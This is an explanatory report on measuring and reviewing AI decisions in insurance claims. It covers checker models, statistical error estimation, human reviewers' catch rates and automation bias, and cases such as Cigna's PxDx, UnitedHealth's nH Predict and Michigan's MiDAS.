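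Insurance may have the same problem. In *InsClaimBench*, models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all made the most mistakes on the same rule, which covers whether a property expense falls under an exclusion. They got it wrong in 39% to 56% of cases. The benchmark doesn't report whether they failed on the same claims, but an insurer would take a considerable risk by using one of these models to check another on exclusions.

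A second model adds the most evidence when it has information the first one lacked. If the first AI misread the date on an invoice and the checker receives only the extracted data, even an excellent checker will approve the claim. A checker that reads the original invoice, looks up the weather record or compares the repair estimate with local prices could catch the mistake. For arithmetic, ordinary software is cheaper and more reliable than another language model. Asking a second model the same question about the same summary will mostly repeat the first one's answer, particularly if the difficulty is in interpreting a clause.

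The insurer can measure the checker's catch rate by counting how many known errors it flags. Estimating an 80% catch rate to within five points takes 246 known errors. Random audits would take about three and a half years to find that many, since 28 audits a day turn up roughly one error every four days. The insurer can create errors faster by changing a date or an amount in correctly decided claims, though these planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones.

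### Making a few human checks go further

Even a biased automated judge can help measure an error rate if people check some of the same claims. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that takes the judge's average over all claims and corrects it by the judge's average mistake on the claims that people also checked.

Over 20 working days, the example insurer pays 28,000 claims automatically, and the checker flags 5.75% of them. Suppose the auditors find six errors in their 560 claims, and the checker flagged 33 of the same claims. The checker overstated the error rate by 27 in 560, or 4.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 5.75% gives an estimate of 0.9%, close to the true 1%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is right on average even if the checker is badly biased.

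This estimate is right on average, but the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The 560 audits alone would give a margin of 0.8 points, so the insurer would do better to ignore the checker. An improved version of the method gives the checker less weight when it is unreliable. Here the best weight is about 0.13, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 620 audits alone.

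The gain is this small because errors are rare and most flags are false. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) reports a better result for conversations with an AI assistant, about half of which were unsafe. The judge overstated the unsafe share by 13 points, but combining its ratings with 100 expert labels was as informative as using 143 to 157 expert labels alone. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, such methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed, and it reports smaller savings in practice.

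When errors are rare, a better plan is to pick all 560 audits at random from the unflagged claims. Reviewers already read all 1,610 flagged claims, so the insurer knows how many of those were wrong and only needs to estimate how many errors the checker missed. If reviewers notice every error in the flagged claims, this plan cuts the margin of error from 0.8 points to about 0.4 at no extra cost. The new margin is approximate because the audits would find only one or two errors in the 20 days.

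Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human labels per segment as a rule of thumb. That is far too few here, because at a 1% error rate, a sample of 50 claims contains no errors about 60% of the time.

### Testing again after every change

An error rate measured on one version of a system is weak evidence about the next, and versions change often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists announcements for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and for a period when Fable 5 was unavailable. An insurer that relied on the model would have had to test two upgrades and find a substitute. Anthropic also routes some biology questions to a less capable model. Ordinary medical claims may rarely trigger this, but a health insurer should test that model too.

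Insurers may also have to replace checkers they trained themselves. OpenAI is closing its service for training custom versions of its models, and existing custom versions will work only until the company retires the underlying models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of whether a trained judge still works when it grades models newer than the ones it learned from.

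The basic test is to run the new version on claims that experts have already decided, which costs about $420 in tokens for 3,012 claims. Most of the expense is the experts' decisions. *InsClaimBench* paid its four experts the equivalent of 35 days' regular pay, and two of them read each of about 380 cases. At $400 a day, that is $37 a case if the 35 days cover all four experts, or $148 if each expert was paid for 35 days. This is much more than a ten-minute review costs because the experts judged every rule separately.

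The insurer can reuse these claims only for a limited time, because policy wordings and repair prices change. Also, if staff keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the test, the system may handle those 3,012 claims well without getting any better at new ones.

The insurer can save much of the labour of checking a new version by comparing its outputs with the old version's. Running both on 10,000 recent claims costs about $2,800. If they disagree on 3%, experts need to decide only those 300 claims. Having two experts spend ten minutes each on every disputed claim costs about $6,700 and estimates the difference between the versions' error rates to within about a third of a percentage point. The comparison can't find mistakes that both versions make, so the insurer still needs its random audits.

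Systems can also get worse when nobody has changed them, because the claims change. If an insurer tests for this every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Merad and colleagues' software uses limits that stay valid however often the insurer checks, but it takes longer to detect a change after a long stable period.

### The yearly bill

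The table totals the costs for a year of 250 working days. It assumes one Opus 5.5 check on every claim, ten-minute reviews of the low-tier flags, 20 segments measured once a year to within half a point, and four changes of model or prompt. It leaves out the flags on other claims, which a person reviews anyway.

| Claims a day | Software checks | Reviewing flags | Measuring error rates | Testing changes | Total per claim |
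|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $70,000 | $224,000 | $669,000 | $38,000 | $2.00 |
| 20,000 | $700,000 | $2.2 million | $669,000 | $38,000 | $0.73 |
| 200,000 | $7 million | $22.4 million | $669,000 | $38,000 | $0.60 |

Measurement makes up two-thirds of the smallest insurer's cost, and accepting a one-point margin would halve the total. A small insurer may be tempted to skip measurement altogether, since the checker would still raise flags without it. The largest insurer spends only 2% of its budget on measurement and nearly three-quarters on people reading flags. Halving the false alarms would save it about $9.6 million a year, more than it spends on all the software checks.

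## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The examples so far assume that reviewers catch 70% of the AI's wrong decisions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, similarly assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. Measured catch rates range from about a third to more than nine in ten. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate for insurance claims, so the evidence comes from similar work, mostly in medicine and law.

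The low figure comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients and could edit each one before sending it. Four replies contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many errors the doctors missed because AI had written the draft.

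The closest match to claims work is a study of debt cases in Los Angeles. If a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, but staff must first check the file against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students review such files, which average about 55 pages. Half the students worked without AI, and the others saw an AI's verdict on each requirement with supporting quotations from the file. The students with AI were more accurate and about 26% faster.

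| What was wrong with the case | Number of defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound cases accepted without AI | Sound cases accepted with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court should refuse judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| The court should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| The creditor should amend the complaint | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

These are catch rates for defects in the files, whether or not the AI had noticed them. The students caught most of the AI's own mistakes but accepted a few in cases that students working alone got right.

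The court itself had done much worse, rejecting none of a random sample of more than 90 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Its attorneys average about four minutes per case. The students had up to ten minutes and an explicit checklist, and they caught eight of the 11 defects of this kind without AI and nine with it. The numbers are tiny, but time and a checklist seem to have improved the catch rate on the worst defects more than the AI did. The AI more clearly helped the students work faster and raise fewer false alarms.

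### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that was for several years the most striking evidence of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Correct suggestions improved some ratings, so these gaps overstate how many good judgments the wrong suggestions spoiled.

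Ten correct answers in a row were enough to establish trust in that experiment. A claims reviewer whose AI is right 98% of the time sees an average of 49 correct decisions between mistakes.

Trials with real language models have since found the same bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice given to half of them, and this group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that kind doesn't remove the problem.

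However, people often keep their own answer when an AI disagrees with it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. When people had reached a correct answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, they kept their own in 80% of cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their minds only 34% of the time. People seem to give a lot of weight to whichever answer they form first. That protects them from bad advice if they have already made up their minds, but a reviewer who opens a file and sees "refuse" at the top hasn't yet formed an answer.

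Automation bias also seems weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received an AI's assessment from notes by doctors who hadn't, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the trial didn't test how doctors responded to planted errors, so it doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

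The most alarming laboratory figures probably exaggerate how often insurance reviewers miss the AI's mistakes, because these reviewers are professionals doing their own jobs. But the doctors who missed two-thirds of the errors in replies to patients were also professionals at work.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When the students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

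Asking more people, the usual remedy, made detection slightly worse. The majority view of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because when each person misses more than half, most of the group will usually miss any given cell. A better rule is to follow up any file that either of two reviewers questions. If their misses were independent, two people who each miss 51% would together catch about 74%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

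The AI's mistakes should be much rarer than one in ten. A reviewer in the example insurer's middle tier spends ten minutes on each file and checks 36 claims a day. If 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong, that reviewer encounters a mistake about every day and a half. In the high tier, where reviewers complete eight files a day, a 5% error rate means one mistake every two and a half days.

The students were amateurs looking at pictures, so their miss rate doesn't apply directly to claims reviewers. But the effect could be especially harmful in audits. If 1% of the automatic payments are wrong, the example insurer's 560 audits over 20 working days should include five or six errors. Auditors who miss half of them will find about three and report an error rate of about 0.5%, half the true rate. The insurer may then move more claims into the lowest tier. The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves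 and its mistakes become rarer, even if reviewers work just as carefully.

### Too little time, too much effort

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved 67 of 560 estimates across a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all estimates) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not change that 7% rate, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. This comparison is only descriptive because too little data remained for statistical tests.

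This experiment doesn't support the common belief that hurried people defer to machines more often. But the experts in it had already recorded their own estimates, a step that most claims systems lack. Hurry may do more harm when it stops a reviewer from forming a view at all. A court attorney with four minutes to check a dozen requirements has about 20 seconds for each, whereas the research assistants who checked the same files for Worledge and colleagues took 14 minutes a case. None of these experiments tested reviews that last a few seconds, like those that reporters described at the US health insurer Cigna.

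The evidence on effort is stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to fix its errors when a correction took extra work or when they held favourable views of AI.

Many review systems make it easier to confirm the AI's decision than to reverse it. Suppose a reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but must spend 15 minutes writing a justification to reverse it. If the reviewer has a target of eight files a day, every reversal leaves less time for the next file. An insurer could remove this pressure by requiring a short written reason for either decision, or by counting the extra minutes towards the target.

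### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who rarely decides a claim from scratch may gradually lose the ability to do so. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other problems. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they got used to working with it. The doctors found precancerous growths less often afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

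*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which hundreds of online workers checked whether sentences written by an AI were true. Working without help, they were right 75% of the time in the first round and 83% in a later one, after the pool of workers had gained practice. This improvement changed how useful the AI's help was. On the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, practised workers who saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence did significantly worse than those who worked without help.

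This is a reason to have people decide some claims unaided, as in the hour a day suggested earlier for trainees. The insurer should also keep measuring, because a screen that helps new reviewers at first could be making them worse within a year.

### A randomised test of risk tiers

The strongest evidence on tiered review remains the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, in which an AI's risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The interim results showed 44% less reading work and more cancers found, but could not show whether the lighter review had missed other cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) answered this by counting the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

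Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below a 20% increase, so the result narrowly passes their test. ICT&health's headline, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), is stronger than the trial supports, because the researchers only described the counts of aggressive cancers.

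Fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer, but the radiologists found most of the cancers, with or without AI. This is encouraging given the prevalence effect, since it suggests that people can find rare things when they train for it and the work is organised around finding them.

The trial didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. The AI also helped them detect suspicious areas, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from the tiers. As in the trial, an insurer can shift labour from low-risk to high-risk files without worse results overall, if the risk scores are good.

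Three conditions that made this possible are weaker or absent in insurance. First, the readers were specialists, and Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* notes that they were moderately to highly experienced, whereas many reviewers after a storm are new. Second, a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time, so the researchers could count the misses. A wrongful refusal may never be discovered, since only about one in nine refused Medicare Advantage requests leads to an appeal. Third, a radiologist gains nothing by calling a sick woman healthy, while an insurer keeps the money when a wrongful refusal stands.

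Copying the trial's use of a second reader would also cost more than most insurers expect. A second 45-minute review of every high-tier claim would require the example insurer to have 20 more reviewers working each day, at a total cost of $8,000 a day. Good scores also need maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its own mammography AI at 12 sites, the live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the thresholds had to be reset.

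### Does a reviewer excuse a faulty system?

Ben Green (2021), a University of Michigan professor, argues that people can't do what rules for overseeing government algorithms require of them. In Green's view, the rules therefore make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Green adds in the Financial Times that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases (reproduced in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

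Suppose an insurer would run an AI without review only if at most 2% of its decisions were wrong, but accepts one that is wrong 5% of the time because a reviewer checks every decision. If reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes, 1.5% of decisions are still wrong, and customers are better off than with the unreviewed AI. If reviewers catch a third, like the doctors in the experiment on patient messages, 3.3% are still wrong, and customers are worse off. The two systems are equal when reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, and few insurers could say whether their reviewers catch that many.

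Without AI, the Los Angeles court had people review every case, and they missed all six of the worst defects in the sample. Law students using the AI did far better, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the AI alone. Review can therefore work, and its quality depends on time, layout and training, which an organisation controls. Even poor review may be worth its cost. With the earlier figures of a 5% error rate, $8,000 of harm per wrongful refusal and $50 per review, checking proposed refusals pays for itself if reviewers catch more than 12.5% of the wrongful ones.

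I find the reply convincing against the claim that people can't oversee AI, but most of Green's criticism of the rules still stands. The court's four-minute reviews would have satisfied a rule that merely requires a person to be involved. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and then win public approval, before they use an algorithm. The law students' results are the kind of evidence agencies would need for the first step.

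A high override rate would not by itself show that reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations only 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges without the score. Other research it covers found that some judges beat the algorithm, so an insurer should look at each reviewer's results, not only the average.

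### Remedies that researchers have tested

Berger and colleagues compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice, with one in which the person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they don't, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. However, the researchers calculated this from answers people had already given, and nobody used the procedure in practice.

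However, the gain came from making better use of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. When the AI was wrong, final decisions were right about 12 percentage points less often than in the usual arrangement. An insurer whose main worry is wrongful refusals may be safer having the reviewer record a decision before seeing the AI's answer, then asking the reviewer to explain any change to that decision.

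The second reviewer also adds cost. In the datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed one. At that rate, the example insurer would need 4 to 10 more reviewers each day for its 160 daily high-tier claims. Disagreement should be rarer on insurance claims. If the AI is wrong on 5% of them and reviewers on 3%, and their mistakes are independent, they would disagree on about 12 claims a day, and second reviews would cost about $600 a day.

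Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of workers different parts of an AI's output for 280 sentences on which it was unsure and right only 60% of the time. Seeing just the AI's search results and quotations helped workers when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. On the sentences the AI had judged correctly, these workers were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for workers without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 62%. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on up to 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than workers without help on those it had misjudged.

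The law students improved even though they saw the AI's verdicts alongside the quotations. Their AI was right on 87% to 98% of judgments, depending on the requirement, so its verdicts were seldom misleading. An insurer could apply both results by showing reviewers a verdict with quotations on ordinary claims, and only the policy clause, invoice and photographs when the AI is unsure. The benefit of evidence disappeared once the workers had practised, so experienced reviewers may gain less from it.

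**Adding known errors.** Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned at once whether they had labelled those correctly. Among the other images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Raising the cancerous share of the known images from 20% to 50% led people to miss fewer cancerous cells among the others, but also to raise more false alarms. An insurer could similarly plant wrong decisions in reviewers' queues and tell them whether they caught each one. In the middle tier, where 2% of files are already wrong, making one file in five wrong would mean adding about 99 planted files to the daily 440, at a cost of $1,100 a day. Planting fewer would still let the insurer measure the catch rate, but probably wouldn't do much to counter the prevalence effect.

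The platform also asked people for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. With the original 20% share of known images, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. The researchers then averaged nine people's probabilities and used the known images to correct for their tendency to guess too low. This reduced the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on 3% of healthy cells. No insurer will pay nine people to review a claim, but it could ask a single reviewer how likely the AI is to be wrong and send the doubtful files to a colleague.

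*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested whether warnings help doctors avoid being misled by an AI's mistakes. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested both warnings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than natural ones, since different models often make the same mistakes. A green light on an answer that every model gets wrong could make a reviewer less careful.

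A traffic light would be especially unreliable for summaries that leave something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on pairs of medical notes, one complete and one with a single error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%. Listing the facts in the original conversation and looking for each one in the note worked better, but still found only 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues report that doctors who reviewed replies to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors. A human reviewer is therefore likely to be better than an AI checker at catching missing facts, provided that the insurer gives them the original file and time to read it.

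## What has happened where review became a formality?

The doctors and law students in those experiments had the file in front of them. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 without opening the patients' files. The investigation, conducted with The Capitol Forum, drew on internal company records and interviews with former employees.

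### Cigna's list

Cigna's system, PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of tests and procedures that the company accepts for particular illnesses. If the diagnosis on a claim didn't match the test or procedure, software marked the claim for refusal. This is a simple lookup rule, not AI in today's sense, and Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the investigation. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

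Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to company records, the doctors refused 300,000 claims over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors signed at least 264,000 of the refusals. Ten-minute reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 people working full-time for the two months.

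Cigna profited from the refusals only because its reviews were so short. Former executives said that refusing a claim after a normal review cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is less than a full review would have cost. Under the review rule in the section on risk tiers, an insurer pays claims that are too small to be worth checking, but Cigna added the test to the list and refused them.

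The 1.2 seconds don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said it was meant to catch unnecessary or harmful care, and the list may have been right about most claims. But a doctor who never opens the file can't notice when the list is wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a patient in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to find one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

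Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right codes. It also said the check doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it takes place after treatment. That is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who has received an unexpected bill may skip a later test.

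Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge agreed with Cigna that three of them lacked standing to claim they had been refused coverage through PxDx. According to Cigna's answer to the complaint, the court also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits under the federal law on employer health plans. Two named plaintiffs remain.

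Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and faces a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. In August 2026 the parties to the California case proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The schedule in force at the time set the trial for the end of November 2027, so a ruling on whether the reviews were lawful is probably at least a year away.

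### UnitedHealth's prediction

nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, based on the records of similar patients. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. As a predictive model, it is closer to today's AI than Cigna's list is. In one case from 2019, a naviHealth document projected that a patient would need 16.6 days in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy during recovery. The patient's lawyer says that naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. A single case can't show whether the prediction caused the refusal.

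The main dispute in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is how much the reviewers decided for themselves. The families of two dead patients filed the suit in November 2023. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth replies that the allegation rests on a "faulty premise", because nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions.

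No figure comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds has emerged for UnitedHealth. The company told the court that thousands of current and former doctors and care coordinators had been involved in notices that end coverage. This suggests that people took part, but it doesn't show that they were free to disagree. STAT, a health news outlet, first reported on the algorithm in March 2023 and later reported that the company set performance goals for staying close to the algorithm's recommendations.

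The judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. A March order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, what savings the company expected, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or data. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, so the central claim is still an allegation.

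The plaintiffs also argue, in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members paid too much for plans that promised human review. If the court agrees, the missing review would count as a loss separate from any care that UnitedHealth refused. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply for class certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027.

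### What Senate investigators found in the insurers' files

Insurers rarely publish the information that would settle such disputes, but the US Senate can demand it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority party's staff on the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The three companies cover nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. The inquiry began in May 2023 and looked at prior authorisation for post-acute care, meaning stays in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals after an illness or injury.

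UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The public could see only its refusal rate for all care, which barely rose, from 7.3% to 7.6%. The rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, with the higher figure coming from the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests.

The files also describe two tools that UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021. The first sorted requests into those that software could approve and those that staff had to review. Reviews became faster with it, and refusals became more common. The minutes of an internal committee attribute the extra refusals to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, but it would be more convincing alongside a count of missed evidence in favour of approval. The second tool pointed nurses and doctors to relevant passages in the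 medical records and cut six to ten minutes from each review. The committee heard that clinicians still had to verify the evidence themselves. The review may have been just as good if clinicians had previously spent those minutes searching for documents, but it was worse if they had spent them reading the rest of the file.

CVS's figures show that an insurer can save far more by refusing requests than by cutting labour. In 2022 the company estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 refusals of requests for such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. CVS also put off a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

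All three companies say that only people issue final refusals, and the investigators did not show otherwise. They found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to refuse care. UnitedHealthcare told them that nH Predict didn't decide who could enter a nursing facility, though press reports suggest that it played a part. The rise in refused admissions is therefore weak evidence for the *Lokken* plaintiffs, whose case also concerns decisions to end coverage. The investigators called the data troubling regardless of whether the refusals came from software or human judgment.

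Refusal rates have continued to rise at some insurers. Humana turned down 6.3% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. In mid-2026, Blumenthal and Republican Senator Josh Hawley asked the three insurers to explain by 28 July how many people review these requests, how many of those are doctors, and what keeps software from unduly influencing the reviewers.

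### Michigan removes the reviewer

Unlike the insurers, Michigan's unemployment agency did not keep a person in the process when it introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. When someone's benefit claim didn't match employers' records, the software sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply in time, it could automatically find that they had committed fraud. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. Like PxDx, MiDAS applied fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense.

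The scale of the problem emerged after claimants and their lawyers went to court in 2015. That August the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement, and it later re-examined the old cases. The agency reported in 2017 that the software had decided 40,195 cases alone, and that 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of human review. But even with staff involved, about 10,000 people received a false finding of fraud.

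Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 its highest court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which agreed that year to pay $20 million to settle the main class action.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Michigan knows its error rate because it re-examined the cases, whether or not anyone had appealed. Health insurers mostly publish only data on appeals. Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and appeal rates for other denials are also low.

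The table's first row repeats the KFF figures from the section on risk tiers, for comparison. The nursing facility figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), in which the US health department's inspector general examined 19 insurers. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the inspector general's results for the two kinds of hospital, and the marketplace plan figures come from an earlier KFF analysis. The last column is the product of the two before it.

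| What the insurer refused | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9 |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17 |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13 |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13 |
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims, 2023 | about 1% | 44% | 0.4 |

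Few people appeal to an outside reviewer after the insurer rejects their internal appeal. Marketplace customers filed at least 5,881 outside appeals in 2024, equal to 4% of the internal appeals they had lost, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

The contractor naviHealth processed half of all requests for nursing facility care and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they processed themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own refusals on appeal. These figures describe naviHealth and its parent company, UnitedHealth, not the nH Predict algorithm.

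Of every 100 refused requests for a nursing facility, 17 were reversed on appeal, one appeal failed, and 82 were never appealed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, depending on those 82. The appeals therefore can't show that nearly all of these refusals were wrong.

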